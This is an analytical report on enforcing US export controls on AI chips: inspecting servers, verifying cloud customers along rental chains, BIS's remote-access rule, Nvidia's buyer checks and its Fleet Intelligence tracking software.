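Testing every server would take too long, but an inspector can learn a lot from a small sample if the inspector picks it. Suppose an inspector switches on 30 servers chosen at random from a very large stock. If half the stock were replicas, the inspector would almost certainly find one. The chance would be 96% if 10% were replicas, and 26% if only 1% were. A sample is therefore good at exposing the wholesale substitution that prosecutors describe, but poor at finding a few missing machines. These figures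 don't hold if the customer chooses the servers or sends photographs of them.

Servers still in their boxes are especially hard to inspect. A customer can say, often truthfully, that a data centre isn't ready yet, and the warehouse may have nowhere to plug a server in. If so, the inspector can have a few boxes taken somewhere with a suitable power supply. The inspector can also reasonably ask for the installation date and return soon after it, since few honest businesses want to leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips in storage while newer chips come out.

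Once the servers are installed, electricity bills can help check how many there are. A thousand eight-chip servers would draw up to about 10 megawatts, so a site that averages half a megawatt is not running a thousand of them near full load. There may be a good reason for the low usage, such as a tenant who has not moved in yet. The bills should come from the electricity company or the landlord rather than the customer, who has an interest in what they show. The bills also don't show what kind of equipment is running, since older servers that no export rule covers use electricity too.

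Inspectors learn more when they arrive with little warning. In the Super Micro case, cameras allegedly recorded two men preparing the replicas before a Commerce Department visit that they knew was coming. Unannounced visits are seldom possible, however, because data centres do not let strangers in and US officials generally need the host country's cooperation to inspect a site abroad. A sales contract can give the supplier the right to visit at a day's notice, which would leave very little time to move thousands of servers.

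An inspection ends with interviews of the people who are supposed to be using the machines. The inspector should find their contact details independently and speak to them without the operator present. A genuine tenant can say how many chips it rents, when it started renting them and what it pays, and the inspector can compare these answers with the contract and the operator's invoices.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
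|---|---|---|
| Visit at short notice | What is on the site that day | Whether it will be there next month |
| Identifier read from a running chip | The seller shipped this chip | Who logs in to it |
| Electricity bills from the supplier | Roughly how much equipment is running | What equipment, and for whom |
| Separate interview with the end user | The tenant exists and knows about the contract | Whether it passes the capacity on |

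A signed promise adds little to these tests. In another case that Covering Katy News describes, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, acknowledged in writing that the chips he was buying could not leave the United States without a licence. He exported them anyway and has pleaded guilty to smuggling. His company dated from 2014, too early for BIS's incorporation-date test to flag it, but it had been inactive until October 2024 and operated from a vacant office suite, which a site visit could have revealed.

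Inspections also have to be repeated, because the temptation to sell the chips remains after the first one. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000 on the international market but fetched about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. An operator who sold 100 racks at that price could make a profit of about $220 million. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quotes Nvidia as saying that it gives diverted systems no service or support, but some buyers are evidently willing to pay the reported price without it. Between inspections, a supplier can use Nvidia's chip-tracking software if the operator has installed it.

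### Nvidia's list of approved buyers

Nvidia appears to have adopted much of this procedure in 2026. In *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* (Reuters, July 2026), Nair relays a Financial Times account based on three unnamed sources. Nvidia reportedly drew up a "white list" of Asian companies that had passed tougher checks, which cut the number authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half. Its staff now visit customers' data centres, verify their contracts and interview end users. The work has focused on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, under US Commerce Department oversight. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

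Halving the list of Asian customers shows how strict Nvidia has become, but it is very weak evidence of how common diversion is, because neither report gives the number of companies that failed for each reason. Some may have failed because their paperwork was poor or because they could not say who owned their tenants. An honest young company with one large customer and a half-built data centre could easily do badly in such a review. The companies that failed, many of them neoclouds, can make changes and apply again, which Nvidia would be unlikely to offer to known smugglers.

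TechRadar, again citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia also requires foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China before they can sign new deals with it. Sales representatives and regional managers told providers about the condition by word of mouth during the summer. It applies worldwide, but not to existing contracts. One Singapore provider complained that it was hard to find enough customers who were neither Chinese nor American.

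Nvidia's condition resembles the BIS test of whether a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre, but a provider can meet Nvidia's condition and still need a licence. Suppose a provider has 10,000 H100s abroad, charges everyone the same price and earns 49% of its revenue from companies headquartered in China. Those companies would be renting 4,900 chips, or about 77.6 million TPP, more than six times the threshold in the November rule. Revenue is also a rough guide to use, because a provider may charge one tenant more than another or earn money from services that need no AI chips.

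The condition at least addresses who uses the chips remotely, which Nvidia could not establish by counting chips at sites such as Megaspeed's. The operator's login records show where a connection enters the system, but many companies route their staff through a private network that exits in another country, often for ordinary security reasons, so the records may not show where the user is. The inspector has to identify a rack's users from contracts, payments and interviews, and these identify no one beyond the tenant that the operator knows about.

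## Reaching the developer who runs workloads on another provider's capacity

A provider that rents to a reseller has to rely on the reseller to say who uses the chips. Since November 2026, data centres and their suppliers have been expected under US export law to look beyond their direct customers, but the law gives them no power to question companies they have no contract with.

In a hypothetical chain, a Malaysian data centre owns 1,000 Nvidia H100s and rents them all to a Singapore neocloud. The neocloud sublets them to a developer registered in Europe, which uses them to train a language model for a client headquartered in China. The chips total 15,832,000 TPP, and compute for restricted companies needs a licence above 12,000,000 TPP. The data centre, the neocloud and the developer have no Chinese owners and have given their real names and addresses, so the usual checks of registers,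 contacts and shareholders would find nothing wrong.

### How far the law follows the compute

The draft rule that BIS published in January 2024 would have required US providers to make sure that each foreign reseller ran its own customer identification programme, and to stop dealing with any reseller that did not. The draft would not have applied to this chain, because the Malaysian data centre is not a US provider. If a US company had owned the chips, the Singapore neocloud would have had to identify the European developer and its beneficial owners. The Chinese client is neither a customer of the neocloud nor an owner of the developer, so its name would still not have appeared in the neocloud's records.

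The remote-access rule covers compute that a data centre supplies "to or for" a restricted company, so it can apply even if the Chinese client never logs in to the chips itself. BIS explains in the preamble, which Holland & Knight quotes, that this includes supplying a customer that is not itself restricted but trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or is "providing SI models to" such a company. SI stands for "super intelligence", the rule's term for AI.

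The European developer fits the first of these descriptions, so the data centre needs a licence from BIS if it knows what the developer is doing. However, a preamble only explains a regulation, and a court could read "to or for" more narrowly than BIS does.

Banks have a lighter duty. In correspondent banking, one bank makes payments on behalf of another bank's customers. The Financial Action Task Force said in 2016 guidance that its standards do not require the first bank to check those customers itself, although it should ask about payments that look suspicious. BIS expects data centres to know about companies even further removed than their customers' customers.

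### What each company can see

| Company | What it can see | What it has to ask | Where its knowledge stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The order and the data centre's address | What customer checks the data centre makes, and who owns its customers | The data centre's account of the neocloud |
| Malaysian data centre | One tenant, its payments and the electricity it uses | Whom the neocloud serves, and whether any of them works for a restricted company | The neocloud's answer |
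| Singapore neocloud | The developer's name, payments and hours of use | Who will receive the model | The developer's answer |
| European developer | The client, the training data and the finished model | Who the client's ultimate parent is | What the client does with the model |

The chip seller is furthest from the client. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the seller's checks as running "two layers deep", which in this case covers the data centre and the neocloud. The developer is a third layer and the Chinese client a fourth. BIS expressly tells sellers to find out whether restricted persons own or control any of the data centre's customers. In this chain the answer is no, so a seller that asked only that question would learn nothing about the client. A seller cannot safely stop there, because BIS says the information must include ownership but does not say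 that nothing else matters.

The seller's position is also easier because its liability depends on what it knew at the time of the sale. If the developer signs its Chinese client a year after the chips arrive, the seller has done nothing wrong. The data centre is still responsible, since BIS treats a later change to a restricted use as a new transfer.

The data centre sees only a Singapore company that pays its bills and keeps 1,000 chips busy. The neocloud may have promised the developer confidentiality and may refuse to say more. That would cause the data centre trouble with its own supplier, which must treat an unanswered question as a red flag. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has a strong commercial reason to insist on an answer.

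The neocloud can see that one customer has had all 1,000 chips working together for weeks, which suggests training. It can't tell whether the developer is training its own model or somebody else's. To find out, it has to ask who will receive the model, a question ordinary sign-up forms are unlikely to include.

It is uncertain whether the neocloud needs its own licence, because it never holds the chips. WilmerHale says the duty falls on anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. Jones Day writes that the company "using or transferring" the hardware for the restricted purpose must obtain the licence, which could mean the neocloud or even the developer. US export law also forbids anyone to cause or assist a violation, so a neocloud that knew about the Chinese client would be unwise to assume that owning no hardware protects it.

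Only the developer knows the whole arrangement, because it signed the contract with the client and will deliver the model. It may also know the least about US chip controls, since it owns no chips and may not know that its servers are in Malaysia. Even if all four companies answered every question truthfully, the data centre could still fail to apply for a licence because nobody had asked the developer about its client.

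### The same chain with 500 chips

If the neocloud had rented and sublet only 500 H100s, the chain would total 7,916,000 TPP, about two-thirds of the threshold, and would not on its own need a licence under § 744.24.

The data centre would still have to ask the same questions, because it cannot know that it is below the threshold until it knows how much capacity its restricted users receive in total. Another 258 H100s serving Chinese companies at the same site would bring the total to 758 chips, just over the threshold. That assumes BIS adds separate customers together, which the rule does not make clear.

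The neocloud can also unintentionally complicate the chip count. Suppose it rents 500 H100s from an operator in Malaysia and 500 from an unrelated operator in Thailand, and its software splits the developer's work between them. BIS counts linked data centres together, and Morrison Foerster notes that the link can be digital, so the software may have linked the two sites. Each operator would see only its own 500 chips and conclude that it was below the threshold.

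The other BIS test, whether a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's capacity, could still apply if the Malaysian site is small. Five hundred chips would be more than half of the site's capacity if it has fewer than 1,000 chips in total.

It is less clear who counts as the user. In the preamble, BIS describes a restricted company that is the main "remote end user", whereas the company that logs in here is European. But BIS gives that description only as an example of hardware supplied "for" a restricted company, and it reads "for" in § 744.24 as covering training on a restricted company's behalf. BIS could argue that the Chinese client is the real user in both cases. The data centre's lawyers would reply that the client bought a model and never used a data centre. BIS's wording of the 50% test probably favours the lawyers, but an operator would take a risk by relying on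 it.

### The developer's own customers

The clearest case is training a model to order for one Chinese client. Many developers instead train models for themselves and then sell access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that "merely" providing a model to a restricted company can bring a customer within the rule.

Suppose the European developer uses its 1,000 H100s to run a translation model for 2,000 businesses. Three of them are Chinese and account for 0.2% of the work. On a broad reading, the data centre is supplying 15,832,000 TPP to a customer that provides models to restricted companies, so the data centre needs a licence. On a narrower reading, only the compute serving the three Chinese businesses counts, which is equivalent to two H100s.

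The passage that Holland & Knight quotes from the preamble does not settle which reading is correct. The narrower reading is more sensible, because the broad one would require a licence for almost any large developer with customers around the world. The broad reading would also make the threshold nearly meaningless, since a single small sale could turn a whole data centre's output into restricted compute. But BIS has not ruled it out, and an operator that guesses wrong may breach export law.

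Models that developers publish for anyone to download are harder still, because the developer has no list of recipients, and some of them will probably be Chinese companies. Publishing a model to the world seems different from providing it to a particular company, but a data centre operator would want BIS to confirm that before renting out thousands of chips on that basis.

The same rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. The developer can therefore send the weights to China without a licence under that control, while the data centre needs a licence for the chips that produced them. This leaves the data centre with the legal risk for a transfer it will never see, but BIS can defend the arrangement on practical grounds, because it is much easier to stop supplying a data centre with chips than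 to stop a file crossing a border.

BIS has not said what would prove that no restricted company is behind a customer. It asks for "sufficient information", which could mean a signed statement from the neocloud or a copy of the developer's contract with its client. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises operators to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing, as well as who the contractual customer is. It warns that a name, an address and a signed certificate may no longer be enough.

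The 90-day period for rentals that predate the rule ends on 17 February 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and a pending application on that date is not enough. If the developer's training run began before the rule took effect, the Malaysian data centre has until then to discover a client three contracts away and get BIS's approval.

### Passing the duty down the chain

The data centre has a contract only with the neocloud, so it must get whatever information and control it needs through that contract. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends banning use by restricted companies and resale to them, and reserving the right to audit, suspend and terminate. It also advises operators to get a written description of what the customer will do with the chips, including any model training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that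 existing contracts may not provide enough information, and that the data centre's contract with the neocloud and the neocloud's contracts with its own customers may both need amending.

Such clauses are easy to add to every contract in the chain. A right of audit also lets the data centre compare the capacity the neocloud rents with the invoices it sends its customers. In a 30-day month, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the invoices account for only 500,000, the data centre can ask whether the other 220,000 were idle, used by the neocloud itself, or supplied to a customer it hasn't disclosed.

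But a company can sign a clause and then break it, just as the Texas businessman acknowledged the export rules in writing and smuggled chips anyway. A typical neocloud also has many customers, so a data centre that suspended the whole contract because of one of them would cut off the rest. It is better for the contract to let the data centre demand that the neocloud suspend only that customer.

A ban on subletting would seem to avoid these problems, because the data centre's direct customer would also be the one using the chips. This suits a developer that rents chips for its own work, but not a neocloud, whose business is subletting. A data centre that relies on neoclouds to fill its racks would lose much of its trade. A workable rule would allow subletting but require the data centre to approve every large subtenant. If the threshold were 100 H100s, the European developer would need approval,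 while a start-up with one server would not. The data centre would have to count subtenants with the same owner as one.

A ban on subletting also misses the last step, because the developer uses the chips itself and delivers a model to its Chinese client instead of renting the chips out. The contract must therefore restrict work done for other companies as well as access by them, and specify whether selling access to a finished model counts.

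The data centre could instead check the developer directly. It would ask for ownership documents, speak to the developer's engineers, and ask to see who will receive the model. This would give the data centre, which bears the legal risk, its own evidence, so it wouldn't have to trust the neocloud's checks. Nvidia reportedly does something similar when its staff interview the end users of its customers' data centres.

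Neoclouds have good reason to resist disclosing their customers' names. The Malaysian data centre may also rent chips directly to developers, and could offer the neocloud's biggest customer a lower price once it knows who that is. Because the neocloud profits by reselling capacity for more than it pays, its customer list may be its most valuable secret. The developer may also have promised its client confidentiality. A contract can forbid the data centre to approach the neocloud's customers, and the data centre can let its compliance team see the names but not its salespeople. The neocloud would still have to trust the data centre to follow these rules, and would find a breach hard to prove.

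An independent auditor could check the developer without naming it to the data centre. The auditor would examine the neocloud's customers, their owners and their large contracts, then certify how much of the capacity serves restricted companies. Banks already share customer information through a central registry run by Swift, the payment-messaging network, so that each bank does not have to send the same documents to hundreds of others. A similar registry for compute would save developers from answering the same questions for every provider, and the body running it could notice a customer that rents modest amounts from several providers. The registry would also be an attractive target for thieves, and access to its records would raise the competition-law questions that worried Egan and Heim.

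No standard certificate of this kind appears to exist for rented AI compute. If one did, its credibility would depend heavily on who chose and paid the auditor. Megaspeed, for example, says it hired a leading US law firm to count its chips and verify its export compliance, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). A full count would help show that no chips had gone missing, but the firm would also have to examine Megaspeed's customers to learn who used the chips. Findings from a firm that Megaspeed pays are less persuasive than findings from one its suppliers had picked.

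The best arrangement is probably a set of clauses in every contract and an independent check of each large subtenant. At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s cost about $17.5 million a year, and a $50,000 audit would add about 0.3% to that. The same audit would make no sense for a customer that rents one server, so only the neocloud would check small subtenants.

### Chinese developers on foreign servers

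The clearest public evidence of intermediaries comes from Chinese tender documents, the notices in which universities and other state-linked bodies announce purchases. Reuters reviewed more than 50 of them in August 2024 and found that at least 11 organisations had sought access to restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services as the provider but went through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for instance, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips.

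These purchases were small. At $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 would rent one eight-chip server for about ten weeks. US law did not generally forbid such rentals, and the buyers advertised them publicly, so they were probably not trying to hide them. The tenders are still good evidence that a check on a cloud provider's customer can miss the actual user. Amazon's customer was the intermediary, and the user could be identified only from the tender.

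Later cases involved far more compute. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent was using advanced Nvidia chips in Osaka that belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company. Tencent had reportedly got access to them through a third party. This arrangement is closer to the worked chain, but there is no sign that Datasection was unaware that Tencent was the user.

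Other Chinese developers have approached foreign data centres openly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* relays a CNBC report that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, was in talks to rent at least 8,000 chips in Europe. Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to run its models but also asked about capacity for training. If the chips were Nvidia B200s, the contract would total at least 288 million TPP, or 24 times the threshold. A data centre could easily identify Moonshot, and since November it would need a BIS licence to supply that much.

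Nscale, a British neocloud, reportedly has about $3 billion in contracts with Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent. One contract is for Tencent to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. If each counts as a single B300, they total 324 million TPP, 27 times the threshold. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times story, labels the item a rumour. Tencent has said in general terms that its rentals comply with the law, including export controls.

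Whether these rentals were lawful depends mainly on their dates. Before 19 November 2026, most lawyers seem to have thought that US export controls allowed them, and Legal 500 still describes the earlier law that way. The US government appeared to start its inquiry from the same position. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were mapping how Chinese developers legally rented chips abroad, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

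BIS now says that its 2023 rule already covered data centres with a restricted company as the main user. This is hard to accept, because Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* quotes BIS as saying in October 2023 that it was concerned about Chinese use of rented infrastructure and "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response". BIS would have had little reason to write that if it had just closed the gap. It could answer that the 2023 rule covered only cases where a Chinese company uses most of a data centre, and that it was still considering the rest. This is possible, but BIS did not explain it to the industry at the time.

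Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that from May 2025 BIS treated training AI models for companies headquartered in China as a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons use. The red flag applied when a company supplied chips or services to a cloud provider anywhere in the world. BIS also warned that it could add a foreign company to the Entity List for training such a model if the model could support those uses. A provider that rented chips to a Chinese developer in 2025 may have acted lawfully, but it had a reason to ask what the model was for.

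Evasion involves more, such as lying about who the user is or setting up a company to hide the user. The Malaysian case that Huang and Lin described comes closest, but the data centre itself suggested the new local company, so the suppliers would have been the ones who didn't know. Based on the reports, Moonshot, Tencent and the tender buyers do not appear to have hidden their identities from the public or the data centres involved.

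The published cases are therefore better evidence of how much compute Chinese companies rented than of how often they deceived anyone. They come from a period when, unlike now, an honest Chinese customer could usually get what it wanted. A Reuters story carried by Khaleej Times on 12 November 2026 reported that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in foreign capacity before new US limits arrived, and that smaller developers were considering the same. A company that can no longer rent in its own name has more reason to look for someone else to sign the contract, so the earlier record is probably a poor guide to how much evasion to expect.

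### The 51% requirement and the sellers' warnings

Before BIS issued its rule, Nvidia was already pressing cloud providers by reportedly requiring that at least 51% of their business come from outside China. Reports differ on what Nvidia counts. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* gives the figure as a share of revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* refers to services sold to non-Chinese companies, and says that Nvidia does not seem to have put the policy in writing. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC account that Nvidia would not sell to customers that rented more than 50% of their chips to Chinese companies.

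Suppose a provider rents 5,200 older chips to Chinese companies at $1.50 an hour and 4,800 newer ones to other customers at $3. Chinese companies then have 52% of the chips but provide only 35% of the revenue, so the provider passes if Nvidia counts revenue and fails if it counts chips. The result can also depend on whether "Chinese" refers to the customer's address or its parent company. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore is Chinese by its parent company but not by its address.

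An unwritten rule benefits Nvidia, which can adjust it for each customer and has no text for a court or a government to quote. The lack of a text is a serious problem for a provider, which cannot show that it complied and may get different answers from two sales managers.

The sellers' later warnings were much stricter. After BIS announced its rule on 16 November, companies that sell Nvidia's chips reportedly told neoclouds that they would get no more chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* attributes this to two people who spoke to CNBC anonymously. Nvidia and BIS did not immediately respond to CNBC.

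In *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, Leon relays another Financial Times report that Nvidia had told server makers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. This is easier to explain than the warnings, because most shipments to those countries have needed a licence since 19 November. Leon also reports that the price of renting B300 chips fell by about 7% in a month as Asian providers looked for American customers. That fits a sudden loss of Chinese demand, but investors were also becoming more doubtful about AI spending in general, and Singh reports that these doubts put neocloud shares under pressure.

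BIS allows Chinese customers to use compute below the threshold, subject to the 50% test, and can license more. The sellers are going further than the law requires because they have little to gain from working out exactly what is allowed. A seller that accepts a neocloud with a few Chinese tenants has to find out how many chips they use, whether they share an owner and whether the number is growing. If it gets this wrong, it may have broken export law. If it refuses the neocloud, it loses one sale, and while chips are scarce, it can probably find another buyer.

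A nationality ban, though, adds very little to customer verification. The neocloud still has to identify its Chinese customers before it can exclude them, and the warnings as reported include no method for doing so. They also penalise careful checking, because a neocloud that traces every tenant's owners and reports a Chinese parent loses its supply, while a less careful competitor can say in good faith that it knows of no Chinese customers. A seller could correct this by demanding evidence of the neocloud's checks as well as its answer. Sellers are already expected to collect that evidence under the remote-access rule.

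The ban also catches the wrong customer in some cases. A Chinese retailer that rents eight H100s in Jakarta to answer questions from Indonesian shoppers has about 1% of the threshold's computing power and may have signed up under its own name. According to the reported warnings, its neocloud would lose the next delivery of chips for serving it. Serving the European developer with 1,000 H100s and a client in China would not have that result unless somebody asked whom the model was for.

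## Monitoring use after sign-up and acting on what it shows

At sign-up, customers say what they plan to do. Once their programs are running, the provider can compare that plan with actual use. It may find that a verified customer's use has grown beyond its stated business, or that the customer has let someone else use the machines.

### What a provider can see

Providers already keep records of use to bill accurately and repair faults. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that providers also keep these records for later investigations, use them to verify some of what customers claim, and restrict customers who break the rules. The records mainly help a provider judge what type of work a customer is doing and how much computation it uses.

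| Record | What it may suggest | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours billed | The most computation the customer can have done | Some chips sat idle |
| Traffic between servers | Constant heavy exchange suggests that many chips are training one model | A scientific simulation, or a model too big for one server |
| Traffic to the internet | Many small requests suggest a model answering users | An ordinary website |
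| Power draw | High, steady draw suggests a long training run | Any other heavy calculation |
| Logins | Who manages the machines, when and from where | Contractors, or a company network that exits abroad |
| Payments | Who funds the work | A parent company or investor pays the bill |

Chip-hours set an upper limit on how much computation a customer has done, but the true figure can be much lower. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 60 days, the provider bills 1.44 million chip-hours. At the chips' full rated 16-bit speed, that would be about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed. At 40% of it, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and at 20%, about 1 × 10²⁴. A provider that also measures how busy the chips are can narrow the range.

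The type of work is harder to determine, and changes in training methods since 2024 have made it harder still. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. During this training, the chips spend a lot of time generating text, which looks much like serving users. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably learn to classify the relevant workloads, but they list making the methods robust to evasion as an unsolved problem. A program that classifies ordinary customers' work correctly 95% of the time could do far worse with a customer who has a reason to disguise it.

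This weakness matters less for the remote-access rule because the rule counts the compute that restricted companies can use, whether they train models or run them, apart from the exclusion for recommender systems. The provider mainly needs to know who benefits, which a power meter can't show.

A provider normally cannot see the customer's code, data or model weights. It owns the machines and could sometimes copy a disk, but contracts and privacy law restrict this, and many customers encrypt their data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing could eventually let customers prove selected facts about their work, such as that they trained on a particular data set, without revealing the data. This would need further research, and it would not show whom the customer was working for.

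### Signs that the customer is not the user

Suppose a medical software company in Kuala Lumpur passes every check at sign-up and rents 64 H100s. Six months later it rents 700, and at a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour its monthly bill has risen from about $93,000 to just over $1 million. A Hong Kong company not named in the contract has started paying the invoices.

The provider should first find out whether the business has grown along with its chip use. A new investor or a large hospital contract could explain both the extra chips and the payments. If the company still has six employees and no new product, the provider has good reason to ask who is using the extra chips.

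Login records can add to the doubt. It would be telling if the engineers named at sign-up never logged in and a group of new users took control of every machine the week after verification. Working hours are less useful here because Malaysia, Singapore and China are in the same time zone. A login from China is also weak evidence, since a Malaysian company can employ a Chinese contractor or send staff to China on business.

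Several accounts registered to supposedly unrelated companies may also work together. They might start and stop within minutes of each other, load the same private software and send each other large amounts of data. A provider that adds up the chips they use may find that five small customers it approved are acting as one large customer. Students on a university course can produce a similar pattern when they all start the same exercise at once, but they would have little reason to exchange data.

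Network records may not show the most important event, the arrival of the training data. The Chinese engineers who carried theirs to Malaysia on hard drives did not need to upload it, so a provider watching for a large transfer from China would not have seen one. Even if they had sent their results home over the network, the transfer would probably have looked like an ordinary backup. Staff at the data centre would have been more likely to notice the visitors and their drives.

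Each of these signs has many innocent explanations, so a provider should again start with its largest customers and look for several independent signs. If a customer is growing rapidly, an unknown payer is a second sign, but a higher bill is not, because growth itself raises the bill.

### Linked sites and later changes of use

An operator under the remote-access rule must keep a running count of the compute it supplies to restricted companies. The count includes all "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators will need a reliable way to measure this compute across their entire customer base.

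Two sites that run one pool of chips, with software sending each job to whichever site has room, clearly fit this definition. Two sites that only store each other's backups probably do not, if "and" means all three features must be present. Most cloud companies fall in between, because their sites share login systems and storage but customers choose where to run their work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises operators to document their method of counting. Morrison Foerster suggests operators also consider separating the compute that serves restricted companies from the rest.

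Cloud customers can often add machines within minutes. If restricted tenants normally use 700 H100s across linked sites but their contracts allow 900, they can reach about 14.2 million TPP, above the threshold of 12 million. The rule concerns "access", so the 200 unused chips may already count. An alarm at 758 chips would come too late, but a firm limit of 757 on those tenants' combined use would avoid the question.

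BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer, so the operator can also come to need a licence without adding any chips. Suppose a Singaporean developer rents 1,000 H100s, and a company headquartered in Shenzhen then buys the developer. The developer now has a Chinese ultimate parent, so the data centre needs a licence to keep serving it at that scale, even though the staff, model and contract have not changed.

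The operator may first learn of such a purchase from the news. A contract that requires customers to report such changes should therefore require advance notice, so that the operator has time to reduce the customer's capacity or apply for a licence. For chip suppliers, National Law Review advises checking whether their procedures can identify a new use after delivery, because checks at the time of sale will not reveal it.

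### What Fleet Intelligence records

Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, began as an optional tool for managing data centres. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had made the software a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia seeking official partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave smuggling and diversion as the reason.

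The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's description, the agent measures each chip's power, temperature, speed, memory and level of use, and logs faults. It also collects data on the server's processors, disks and network, and on the containers (packaged programs) running on it. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* also lists operating system and driver versions among the data collected. The agent sends this information to an online service hosted by Nvidia, where the operator can view its chips by location. A separate function uses cryptography to verify the hardware's integrity.

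None of these descriptions includes the name of the company renting the chip. A container's name might hint at a tenant or a project, but it would not show who owns the tenant. If a restricted company rents a chip in Johor, legitimately or secretly, the software will report that the chip is there, healthy and busy.

The software should be better at finding a chip that has moved. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that Nvidia could estimate a chip's country from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal from a server in Singapore reaches a chip and returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow response proves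 much less, because a congested network can also delay the signal from a nearby chip.

Hardware tracking would have been useful in a case mentioned in *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Bloomberg reported finding advanced Nvidia hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a Malaysian customer. If those servers had been running the tracking agent, their reports would have either come from a new place or stopped. A chip that stops reporting may only be under repair, so somebody would still have to visit.

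An operator may also be unable to install Nvidia's agent everywhere. Some customers rent a whole server and control all its software, including the operating system. To run the agent there, the operator would need their agreement or would have to change the contract.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a small part of the world's stock, since CoreWeave alone had more than twice as many in early 2025. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system will let Nvidia verify chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections. It also reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for providers that do not comply, though the risk of losing future deliveries from Nvidia may be enough of a penalty.

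### What counts as knowing

In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so officials can infer knowledge if a company consciously disregards facts it has or avoids learning more. A provider that notices the Hong Kong payments and decides not to ask about them is therefore in a worse position than one that asks and receives a convincing lie.

This definition gives companies a reason not to monitor customers, because a company that collects more information can be accused of ignoring more facts. The remote-access rule partly corrects this for chip sellers, because a data centre's failure to answer questions about its customers "presumptively provides" the seller with knowledge, according to wording quoted by National Law Review.

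A seller might rebut the presumption by having an independent auditor examine the data centre's contracts, or by speaking to the tenants itself. The reason for the data centre's silence does not seem to matter. A local privacy law that prevents it from naming its tenants to an American company has the same effect as a refusal. The data centre would then need a method that satisfies both laws, such as an auditor's count that omits names.

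As worded, the presumption applies to a seller dealing with a data centre. It does not expressly apply to a data centre dealing with a tenant that does not answer its questions. That case still falls under BIS's ordinary guidance on red flags and the general definition of knowledge. In practice, though, a data centre that cannot get answers from its tenant has none to give its supplier, and it could lose its next delivery long before a court considered what it knew.

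According to National Law Review, BIS may also inform a company that particular items carry an unacceptable risk of prohibited use, and the company then needs a licence regardless of what it believed before.

### Resolving a doubt

Suppose the data centre that rents 700 H100s to the software company in Kuala Lumpur also openly rents another 100 to a Chinese retailer. If the software company's chips really serve a Chinese developer, restricted companies have a total of 800 chips, or 12,665,600 TPP. That puts the data centre over the threshold if it must add the two rentals together.

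The operator should save its login, billing and network records before it contacts the customer, because a dishonest customer may delete its own records once it learns of the inquiry. The operator should also stop the account from adding more compute. It can then ask who is paying and why, who manages the machines, and who will receive the results, and ask for supporting documents. A two-week deadline would give an honest company time to find its contracts without leaving the inquiry open indefinitely. If the evidence already makes prohibited use very likely, the operator should reduce the account's compute at once, because the law still applies while it waits for an answer.

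| What the operator finds | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The company has a genuine new contract and its investor is paying | Record the evidence and let the account grow again |
| The real user is a restricted company | Hold restricted use below the threshold, or stop the excess and apply for a licence |
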